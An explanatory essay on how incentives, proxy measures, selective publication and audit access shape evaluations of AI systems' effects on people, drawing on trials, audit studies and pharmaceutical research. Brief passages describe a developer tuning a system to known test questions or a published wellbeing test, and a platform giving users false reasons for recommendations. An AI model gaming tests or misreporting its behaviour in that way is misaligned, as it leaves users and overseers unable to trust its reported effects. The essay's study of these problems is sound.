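# How organisations' incentives and governance affect the accuracy of evaluations of AI's effects on people

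## What is an evaluation of an AI system's effects on people?

An evaluation of an AI system's effects on people is an organised attempt to find out what the system does to the people who use it or the people it helps make decisions about. Companies, public bodies, universities and newspapers all do such work, under names such as trial, audit and impact assessment. Much AI testing has a narrower aim. For example, a company that sells a chatbot may ask it several thousand factual questions and count the correct answers. This measures how often the chatbot is right on questions of that sort, but not whether people who talk to it every evening are better or worse off after a month.

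### Outputs, use and effects

An evaluator can study a system's outputs (the answers, scores or rankings it produces), how people use those outputs, or the resulting effects on people's health, mood, money, opportunities or rights. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish "first-order" effects, the immediate outputs, from "second-order" effects, the longer-term consequences of use. AI evaluators usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Schwartz and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure only first-order effects because they leave out how people interpret outputs and act on them.

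The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured outputs, use and effects in a single trial (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It randomly assigned 2,302 people to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then in wide use. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. On review, 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter had kept those from the participants. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had sought advice said they had followed it, but their wellbeing was no higher than that of the control group. Either the safety figure or the 75% alone would have suggested a better result. Because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, it cannot show whether either kind of conversation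 was better than none.

People can also make poor use of a model's good outputs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read short medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Given the full scenarios directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. Participants also left correct suggestions out of their final answers. Neither exam-style medical benchmarks nor tests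 with simulated patients predicted these failures. The models date from 2024 and the gap may have narrowed since, but finding out would require another test with real people.

AI systems affect many people who never use them. When a recruiter uses a program to rank CVs, for example, the ranking affects job applicants, who see at most the decision. Effects may also build up slowly. *CIRCLE* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI in everyday settings, attributes the psychological harm linked to over-reliance on chatbots to patterns of interaction over time. An evaluator who checks messages one by one could find every message acceptable and still miss this harm.

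### What wellbeing covers

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, treats wellbeing in its *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) as including income, health, skills, safety and social connections as well as how people feel. Subjective wellbeing is the part that only the person concerned can report, and the OECD divides it into three components. Life evaluation is a considered judgement of one's life, or of some aspect of it. Affect is feeling or mood, usually at a particular time. Eudaimonia is the sense that one is living well: that what one does is worthwhile, and that one is competent, autonomous and growing.

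Researchers measure all of these mainly by questionnaire. They assess life evaluation by asking how satisfied people are with their lives. They assess mood by asking about the present moment or the past day, because answers about a short period are the most accurate. Many studies of AI add symptom scales from medicine, such as the PHQ for depression, the GAD for anxiety and the UCLA scale for loneliness. Some of these scales have a clinical threshold, so researchers can count the people who cross it as well as compare averages. Luettgau and colleagues did this and found that roughly 6–8% of participants in each group had worsened by that standard at follow-up. The rate was similar among those who had talked about hobbies. Without that comparison, readers could have mistaken the figure for harm done by the advice.

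An evaluation's result can depend on which feelings it measures. In a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app for students, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a benefit for positive feelings such as calm and no detectable change in depression, anxiety or anger. Timing matters just as much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some used versions adjusted to seek a relationship with the user, and others used versions adjusted to keep their distance. The relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, by about 2.5 percentage points, so a company that asked its users only how they felt at the end of each chat would have recorded a benefit. After the month, however, the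 difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's scores spread), with a margin of 0.05 either way.

### Proxy measures and construct validity

Evaluators can't measure wellbeing directly from server logs, so they use a proxy measure, which is something easier to count. For example, they may use time spent in an app as a proxy for satisfaction, or a benchmark score as a proxy for usefulness. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its makers say it captures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmarks for language models, divides construct validity into parts. One is content validity, or how fully a test covers the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. A depression scale has little content validity as a measure of overall wellbeing, because a person without symptoms may still find life pointless.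 Another part is predictive validity, or how well a result predicts later performance, and the medical benchmarks did poorly on it.

AI also makes evaluation harder because it can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of fluent or wordy text, which may earn higher marks for a person who writes with an AI tool even if they are no better at writing.

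Any measure of an abstract quality needs a proxy, which becomes a problem when nobody checks it. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a review of AI benchmarks found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and a little under half reported no evidence or argument for their validity. Buyers of AI systems often cannot do these checks themselves. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) observes that many have no evaluation staff and rely on ready-made tests, which rarely address the questions they care about most.

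### Impact assessments and the choice of impacts

An impact assessment is a structured account of what a system does or may do to people, usually written by the organisation that builds or uses it. Canada's federal government requires agencies that use automated decision systems to complete one. Agencies answer questions such as whether the stakes of the decisions are very high and whether their effects are reversible, and their answers determine the system's risk tier. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes proposals for stronger versions, in which developers would submit the assessment to a government agency that could order public consultation and changes to the system.

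The contents of an impact assessment are partly a matter of choice. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that "impacts" are constructs, categories that an organisation and those it answers to agree on and then use to stand in for harm. Harm is particular to a person and a place. An institution that wants to compare and act on harms has to turn them into standard measures, which loses some information. In the paper's model case, an environmental assessor estimates how much more polluted a river will be with a project than without it. This estimate doesn't measure the illness, inedible crops and lost pleasure of clean water that are the reason for the assessment. For AI systems, the best-developed metrics compare classifications across demographic groups, so an assessment is most likely to detect differences of that kind.

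It also matters who judges the account. A US environmental agency can make a developer change its plans, but a company that commissions an assessment of its own effect on human rights decides which impacts to address and may end up defining compliance for itself.

Metcalf and colleagues give the example of Facebook in Myanmar. In 2018 the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility assessed the company's role in the conflict there, from which about 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. The report followed international guidelines and recorded, as an impact on the right to security, that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. Metcalf and colleagues say it never mentioned the refugee crisis. Facebook published the report, which is unusual, and removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including the commander-in-chief's.

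In a second case, a program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scored reports of child abuse for the staff who decided which to investigate. It predicted whether someone would report the child again if the office took no action, and whether the child would go into foster care if the office investigated. Both outcomes depend on what neighbours and officials do. The writer Virginia Eubanks pointed out that neither is the abuse itself, and that the program could overlook a child whose suffering no agency had noticed.

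The argument is conceptual rather than statistical, and two cases cannot show how often recorded impacts differ from real harm. The authors do not regard constructs as fictions, but they want them to be closer to the harm. They also want outside experts and the people at risk to help choose them, because no assessment can prove by itself that its list of harms is complete. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a companion piece by Watkins, Moss and colleagues, adds that timing also affects the list, because before launch an assessor has only earlier cases and the system's behaviour in the laboratory to go on.

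### Audits and the people who do them

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, followed by a report of the findings. It covers only what the criteria cover, so a hiring tool may pass an audit that compares selection rates for men and women and still reject good candidates because of a gap in their CV. The organisation being examined is the auditee. In a first-party audit the auditee examines itself, in a second-party audit it hires a contractor, and in a third-party audit the examiner is a body that the auditee neither hires nor controls.

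*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) gives the fullest picture of AI auditing. It identified 438 people at 189 organisations, collected 152 survey responses and included ten interviews. Only 56 respondents had worked on an audit, most respondents lived in the United States, and the field has grown since, so the percentages below are rough. About 77% of the auditors checked a system's accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, and about half checked whether people had any way to report harm. Only 7% used a standardised framework, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee did not make.

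What evaluators can see depends on where they stand:

| Evaluator | Usual view | Usual blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Code, data, design decisions, live users | Harms that the product does not log |
| Consultancy | Whatever the contract opens up | Anything the client holds back |
| Academics | Volunteers whom they recruit, and answers to their own test inputs | Company logs and internal experiments |
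| Regulator | Documents that the law lets it demand | Daily experience of the people affected |
| Journalists | Leaks, public records, data they collect themselves | The system's inner workings |
| Campaign groups | People who come forward with complaints | How common the complaint is |

In the field scan, 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, while no first-party auditors did. But access does not determine which questions a team asks. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers ran a five-day trial, with 992 paid participants, of chatbots that adapt to the individual user. They noted that effects on people's view of themselves and on their relationships remained largely unexamined.

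Outsiders have found ways to evaluate AI systems despite poor access to them. Reporters at ProPublica analysed a commercial score for the risk of reoffending and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Academics in the Gender Shades project ran photographs through publicly sold facial analysis software and found that it made the most errors on dark-skinned women. Insiders sometimes depend on outsiders. An audit lead at a technology company told the field scan's interviewers that finding out about harm meant "really relying on activists to be active".

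### What makes an evaluation accurate

An evaluation of an AI system's effects on people is accurate when the evaluators study the effects that matter to those people, measure them validly and report what they find. Accuracy does not depend on whether the findings are favourable, so a careful trial that finds a benefit or no harm is still accurate. It does depend on the claim the findings are used to support. A benchmark result may be a sound measure of a chatbot's answers but become misleading when a company offers it as proof that the chatbot is good for its users.

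Outsiders can often judge an evaluation's question and measure from its published method. Reporting is harder to judge, because outsiders can't inspect unpublished results. When the field scan's researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several of the others said that agreements with their clients forbade them from sharing it.

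## How do incentives make an evaluation inaccurate?

An organisation that controls an evaluation of its own system chooses the question, the measure, the sample of people or cases, the analysis, which results to release and what to do about them. Any of these choices, if self-interested, can make the system look better than it is, and most such choices involve no false statement. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe many ways technology companies can shape what scientists learn about their products, and argue that these typically don't require fraud.

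Medicine has better evidence than computing on how incentives bias evaluations, because drug companies and independent researchers often test the same products. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, a systematic review of 30 studies, found that the odds of a result in the sponsor's favour were about four times as high in company-funded research as in other research. Thirteen of the studies also compared the quality of the methods, and none rated the company-funded work as poorer, so checking only whether each trial was competent would have missed the bias. The effect may differ in size for AI, but the mechanisms behind it are not specific to drugs.

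### The question

An evaluator can correctly answer a question that matters little. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives the example of US Federal Trade Commission privacy settlements, which often require a company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessor compares the programme with the company's own goals, not with an external standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessor may have been right that Google followed its own plan.

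Companies can also fund good research on some other cause of the harm. Coca-Cola funded studies of the link between inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Both links are real. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction". They argue that technology companies do the same when they fund research on users' behaviour, such as studies of labels that discourage people from sharing false posts, and neglect research on the platform's design. Funding may not fully explain the focus on users, because outside researchers have had few tools for studying a platform's algorithms and many would have studied users anyway.

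### The incentive not to look

A company can also decide not to study its product's effects on people at all. Let B be the money the company would gain from a study, after costs, by improving its product. Let q be the chance that the findings surface in court, and L the extra damages the company would owe because it had known about the harm. A company that cares only about money will commission the study only if B is greater than q × L.

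Suppose B is $2 million, L is $50 million and q is 10%. The expected legal cost is $5 million, which is more than B, so the company does not commission the study. If q were 2%, the expected cost would be $1 million and the study would go ahead. The break-even point is a 4% chance of disclosure.

L tends to rise with the seriousness of the harm that the company suspects, so unless B rises just as fast, the company has less reason to investigate more serious harms. A rule that makes internal documents easier to obtain raises q, so it may expose existing studies while discouraging new ones.

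Direct evidence of such reasoning is scarce because companies that avoid creating records leave little to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an allegation by Meta employees that company lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual-reality headsets. They also point out that technology companies cannot easily stay ignorant. An online service routinely records its users' behaviour, whereas an asbestos manufacturer had to decide to gather health data.

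Public bodies have a similar problem. Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1970s paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell, explains why American administrators resisted evaluation of their programmes. Evaluating a programme amounted to evaluating the agency and its directors, who had good reason to expect disappointing results. Governments tended to give special programmes the hardest problems and too little money. Backers had also exaggerated the programmes' likely benefits to get them started, so even a good programme fell short of its promises. Campbell called this the "overadvocacy trap". An agency would be in the same position if it bought an AI system on the promise that it would halve a backlog, and the system cut the backlog by only a fifth.

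### The measure

A proxy measure can work well until somebody has a reason to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by controlling whichever measure of the money supply had moved most closely with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the measures the banks had chosen broke down worst. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of his account of the phrase, he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

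People spend more time in the apps they like, so time spent is at first a fair measure of satisfaction. If managers then reward a team for increasing time spent, the team could make the app more enjoyable, but it could also send more notifications or make conversations harder to end. Time spent rises either way, so it is no longer a good measure of satisfaction.

Goodhart adds that a regulator that has set a target may overlook manipulation by the organisations it supervises, because it wants to show that it has met the target.

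Proxies can still be useful. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a metric can fail, and in all of them the metric was helpful at first but people then optimised it too hard.

Campbell proposed a similar law for social statistics, which says that the more people use a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, schools paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and that they had achieved it. An AI developer that tuned a chatbot to a published wellbeing test could make the same defence.

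Other cases involved no cheating. When managers at an employment office rated staff by how many people they interviewed, the interviews became quick and ineffective. Staff rated by how many people they placed in jobs concentrated on those who were easiest to place. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, though it came from schools, police forces, Soviet factories and the US army in Vietnam.

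A company's measure can also overstate its product's benefits from the start. Twitter (now X) studied whether user-written notes correcting misleading posts reduced the spread of those posts. Its researchers measured engagement only after a note had appeared, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that most of the sharing had already happened by then. The researchers would have reached a very different conclusion if they had counted all the sharing.

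### How funding can bias a field of honest researchers

A whole field can settle on a measure that makes products look good without any company changing a researcher's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks, on the theory that fewer irregular beats meant fewer heart attacks.

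Manufacturers funded the researchers who counted heartbeats. The money helped them publish more, and some went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. Their method became the usual one, even among researchers without company funding. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial, in which many industry-funded researchers played leading roles, showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. One estimate is that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

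Morganroth held his views before the companies funded him, so an inquiry would not have found that their money had corrupted him. The companies had chosen people whose methods suited them. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, and they built a simulation to test whether it could mislead a field where funding changes no one's opinions.

In the simulation, 20 researchers compare giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, with withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. In each round, every researcher runs trials of the option they currently think is better. They then update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Each researcher's method has a random bias, so some methods make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher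 leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

The company's only action is to pay for extra trials by any researcher whose method puts the drug's success rate more than three percentage points above the true figure. These trials give colleagues more evidence in the drug's favour and make newcomers more likely to learn the favourable method. The more trials the company paid for, the less often the field settled on the right answer. When all the researchers used equally good methods, the company had nobody to select and its money had no effect.

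Independent funding from a public agency made the field less accurate when the agency supported the most productive researchers, because company money had already boosted the output of the researchers the company favoured. The field was much more accurate when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

A simulation can show that industrial selection is possible, but not how common it is. The simulated researchers also never discover that their methods are biased, whereas the cardiologists eventually ran a trial that counted deaths. Still, the heart-drug case has an obvious parallel in chatbot research. Mood at the end of a conversation is quick and cheap to measure, but it can improve when longer-term emotional health does not, as happened in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A company could fund academics who already preferred the quick measure, without having to change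 anyone's mind.

### The sample and the analysis

The choice of participants can hide a harm or create an apparent benefit. Many experiments on social media ask existing users to take a short break. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that such experiments understate harm, because damage that has built up over years is unlikely to disappear in a few weeks. A person who leaves a platform can also still be affected by it through the people around them who stay. The objection is strongest for slow harms such as depression, and much weaker for effects on daily mood. Researchers often have little choice but to study existing users, because most people have already used the popular platforms.

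The opposite error is to recruit people at their worst. Campbell mentions rumours that some American school programmes admitted only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test. Some of those pupils would have scored low only because they had a bad day, so the group's average would have risen on a second test even without any teaching. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A wellbeing app that recruits people when they are unusually unhappy will appear to help them unless the evaluators also follow similar people who do not use it.

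Analysts also make choices after the data are collected. If a team tests 20 independent outcomes and the product affects none of them, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Careful researchers therefore demand stronger evidence when they test many outcomes. But a team that applies this correction only to harms will find too few harms relative to benefits.

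Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that two studies involving Meta applied different standards of statistical significance. One study, of benefits to wellbeing, used a lenient 10% threshold. The other, a study of the 2020 US election that Meta carried out with academics, corrected for multiple comparisons. It estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect) of 0.015. The correction raised the p-value to 0.076, so the researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would still have passed the 10% threshold. Readers therefore cannot compare the two studies' conclusions directly. The correction was good practice, and the contrast does not prove that anyone chose a threshold to suit the company.

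A company can also test several study designs on its users in private, then publicly register the one that gives the most favourable result. The registered study may be biased even if it follows its plan exactly.

### Which results to release

Selective reporting can hide a harm even when every study is honest. Suppose a chatbot lowers its users' wellbeing by 0.10 SD. Many teams study it, each with a standard error of 0.10, so chance typically moves an estimate about 0.10 away from the truth. The company releases only the studies with estimates of harm below 0.05.

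That cutoff is half a standard error below the true value, so about 31% of estimates will fall below it. The average of the released estimates is 0.10 − 0.10 × (0.352 ÷ 0.309), or about −0.01, where 0.309 is the share of estimates below the cutoff and 0.352 is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. Anyone who read all the published studies would conclude that the chatbot did no harm, and might even suspect that it helped slightly.

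The published studies would also make readers too confident. If the teams ran 20 studies, the company would publish about six. A reviewer who combined those six in the usual way would get a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.07, which excludes the true harm. Publishing more studies under the same rule would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. More precise studies would help somewhat. With a standard error of 0.05, the published average would be about 0.02, and the company would have to withhold five out of six studies.

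*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives, some sponsored by the drug's manufacturer and some not. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a rival's drug, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

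Most of the difference came from which trials were published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the sponsorship effect shrank. Doses, trial lengths and patients' characteristics explained little of the difference, though sponsors may have made design choices that the data did not capture. The trials were randomised, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug, but these good methods did not protect readers from selective publication.

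Withholding a study is not in itself a lie. It becomes one if the company then states that it has no evidence of harm.

### What happens after the report

An accurate report can still mislead people who assume that its existence means somebody has fixed the problem. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explain in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* why an organisation might want a report for its own sake. They argue that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they improve the work. A company sets up a safety department because it would look negligent without one. Its no-smoking signs help it avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. An economic analysis of a plan may reassure investors even if nobody has read it, and managers can cite it to show that they were prudent if the plan fails.

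Organisations keep such structures apart from their daily work, a practice Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection and evaluation. An impact assessment that a company files on launch day, after engineers have made all the decisions, would be an example.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied similar ideas to employment. American civil rights law banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman argued that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. Through this symbolic compliance, in Edelman's account, employers helped to write the standard as well as evading it. AI companies could do the same where a law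 requires an audit but doesn't define a good one.

In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argues that the public expects more of audits than they can deliver. Organisations also put more and more of their work into a form auditors can check, which can damage the work. Counting interviews caused the same problem at Campbell's employment office.

Such theories explain how empty procedures can survive, but they do not establish how many procedures are empty. Facebook's civil rights audit of 2020 was harshly critical, yet it did not bind the company to change anything, and one campaigner told the German Marshall Fund's source, National Public Radio, that without action it was "a road map without a vehicle". Laura Murphy, who led the audit, credits it with important practical results. Inaction is certainly common, to judge by the auditors' answers in *Who Audits the Auditors?*

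### When the opposing incentives should win

Companies also have reasons to want accurate evaluations. A company that misjudges its product will probably make a worse one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have strong reasons to deal with a problem before it becomes a scandal or a regulatory case. Companies also know their products better than anyone else and hold the best data on them.

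The law can also encourage companies to run studies if courts penalise them for failing to test. The company in the earlier example declined a study worth $2 million to it because the expected legal cost was $5 million. Suppose that without the study it would face a 10% chance of paying $40 million for negligently failing to test its product. The study would then save it an additional expected $4 million. The total benefit would be $6 million, which exceeds the legal cost, so the company should run the study.

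Wanting a better product gives a company a reason to find out about the harms its product causes, but no reason to tell anyone else about them. The company has a reason to publish only if staying silent would be worse for it, for instance because outsiders are likely to discover the harms anyway.

Whether a company discloses a harm it has found depends largely on whether it can afford the remedy. A manufacturer that can fix a fault cheaply, or survive a recall, may well disclose it. Asbestos companies noticed lung damage among their own workers, and in the late 1970s Exxon's scientists accurately predicted global warming. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that both industries kept quiet because they could not act on their findings and preserve their profits.

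It also matters whether customers can judge the product for themselves. *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* contrasts cars, which buyers and governments can inspect one by one, with schooling, whose results are much harder to discredit. A chatbot's mistake about the dose of a common medicine is easy to expose, like a fault in a car. A user can send a journalist a screenshot, and the developer can usually correct the mistake without losing revenue. Dependence on a companion chatbot is harder to judge, like the results of schooling, because it develops slowly and has many possible causes. If the most dependent users also pay the most, the company has little reason to look for the harm and a strong reason not to publish evidence of it.

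## How do auditors measure effects on people?

Auditors have seven main methods for finding out what an AI system does to people, but most of them don't measure those effects directly. For example, a review of documents shows what an organisation planned, and a test of outputs shows what its system produces. Each method also needs a different kind of access, which the organisation being audited can often refuse.

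| Method | Access it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Review of documents and governance | Policies, records and staff | What the organisation planned and recorded |
| Scripted tests of outputs | The ability to send inputs | How the system responds to those inputs |
| Test accounts | Ordinary user accounts | What a user with a given profile would see |
| Usage logs | Company records, or data that users donate | What real users saw and did |
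| Surveys and interviews | The people affected | What they remember, feel and believe |
| Comparison of outcomes between groups | Decisions, and each person's group | Whether some groups fare worse |
| Randomised experiments | Participants, and control over who uses the system | What the system caused |

### Reviewing documents and governance

In a governance review, the auditor chooses criteria, collects the organisation's policies and records, interviews staff and checks whether they follow written procedures. The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by a forum of four UK regulators, gives the example of a platform that uses software to moderate hate speech. The auditor would compare the platform's definition of hate speech with the legal one and find out which posts the software handles alone and which it passes to a human.

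The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. The first audits relied on techniques from financial auditing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the published reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditing standard behind these reports provides for five techniques: inspecting records or code, watching a procedure, questioning people who know the system, confirming facts with third parties, and repeating a procedure independently.

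These techniques suit a ledger, which keeps working the same way unless somebody changes it. But a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees, may keep learning from new data. TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence about all the changes to its recommender to determine whether users' settings had worked throughout the audit period.

The audited company writes most of the evidence in a governance review, and it can benefit from a lenient definition of what the law requires. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing profiling-based advertisements to users they know "with reasonable certainty" are minors. Meta's auditors interpreted this as referring to users' stated age, so their method could not detect children who had lied about their age. YouTube's auditors reported that the platform distinguished minors from adults with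 "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figures. The confidential versions of these reports may describe more testing than the public ones.

### Testing outputs with scripts

In a scripted test, the auditor decides what would count as a failure, writes a set of inputs, sends them to the system and scores the responses. To test a program that ranks CVs, for example, an auditor could submit pairs that differ only in the applicant's name. If the program consistently scores one name lower, the name must be the reason. This is strong evidence of how the program behaves but weaker evidence of what happens to applicants, because a recruiter may overrule the ranking.

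Testing can reveal failures but cannot rule out others. The DRCF points out that an auditor would have to try every possible input to know every output. A developer that learns the test questions in advance can also correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Auditors often test a website by writing a program that collects its pages automatically, which is known as scraping. They may instead request data through an API, an interface the company provides for other people's software. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a small, legitimate change to a page's layout can break a scraping program, and a public API may not supply the data an auditor needs. A company can therefore obstruct a study without openly refusing to cooperate.

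### Imitating users

Many platforms show each user something different, so auditors create test accounts, also called sock puppets. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, sets out the usual steps. The auditor chooses a question, designs user profiles and sequences of actions to match it, runs the accounts and analyses what the platform shows them. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* used 100 automated accounts to find out what TikTok's algorithm would learn about them and recommend. The UK's advertising regulator used similar accounts to check whether children were seeing gambling advertisements.

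Auditors who rely on a platform's own explanations can record false information, which test accounts can expose. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gave users for recommending videos. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

Auditors can use such methods without the company's cooperation, which helps to explain why mostly academics and civil society groups use them. The Ada Lovelace Institute told the UK Parliament that these groups had carried out the overwhelming majority of the technical platform audits it found, and that industry laboratories had carried out none. But a platform can still obstruct an audit by closing test accounts, and auditors told the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) that they risked legal sanctions for scraping.

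Scripted audits also have trouble imitating real users. A script behaves more simply than a person, and the length of a session or the details of a profile can change an audit's conclusions. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) avoided this problem by recording, for 11 months, a Reddit feed that is available to everyone, but this method does not work for personalised feeds. Even a script that imitated a person perfectly would measure only exposure to content, not effects such as anxiety.

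### Analysing usage logs

*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) recommends observing real users, with their own browsing histories, to overcome the shortcomings of test accounts. An auditor with usage logs decides which events to count, such as seeing a certain kind of post or using an app after midnight, and then compares the counts across users, periods or versions of the product.

The company holds the most complete logs, but outsiders can ask users to donate their own data, for instance by installing a browser extension that records what a platform shows them. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that lets rideshare drivers donate their trip and pay records to labour organisers, who would otherwise have to collect and read screenshots. Donated data avoids the company's restrictions but covers only volunteers. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that researchers had only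 got such audits to work on desktop computers, so the audits could miss what happened on phones.

An auditee can influence an audit of its logs by choosing which events to record, how long to keep them and which extract to hand over. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which companies delayed promised data, did not provide it, or supplied data with errors that undermined published research. Even complete logs record only behaviour, such as time spent, so they measure wellbeing only indirectly.

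### Asking the people affected

A survey team defines a population, draws a sample, asks everyone in it the same questions and weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population. Interviewers speak to fewer people for longer, and can learn about harms that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire. For example, researchers have interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers about how they understand the algorithms that assign their work and evaluate their performance. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that regulators use such interviews to decide what to investigate next.

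Survey answers can be inaccurate because people forget or may give the answer they think the interviewer wants. A survey alone also cannot show whether one thing caused another. If heavy users of an app are lonelier than light users, the app may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have turned to the app.

An audited organisation can distort a survey by choosing whom to ask and when. A company that surveys people inside its own app will miss people who stopped using it because it made them miserable. It may also ask when answers are likely to be favourable, such as at the end of a conversation with a chatbot.

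### Comparing outcomes between groups

Auditors can sort people into groups, calculate how often each group gets a good outcome and compare the rates. Audits of hiring tools in New York City use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Some comparisons need a long follow-up. ProPublica tested the reoffending scores mentioned earlier by comparing the predictions with what happened over the next two years.

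A comparison can reveal a gap but doesn't explain it, and a hiring tool that rejected applicants at random would pass.

An audit's result can depend on which data the auditor uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) illustrates this with New York's rules, under which auditors normally use records of past decisions and may leave out some periods if they disclose it. Auditors are not allowed to infer an applicant's race or sex, so the analysis by race or sex excludes applicants who did not state theirs. If there are too few records, auditors may use test data instead, and the results can vary widely depending on how that data is constructed. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), an interview study of New York's auditors, found that difficulty getting data was a major obstacle to completing audits.

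### How much access does an auditor need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity as it processes an input, and can also train it further. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation, details of how people use the system, and the results of internal tests.

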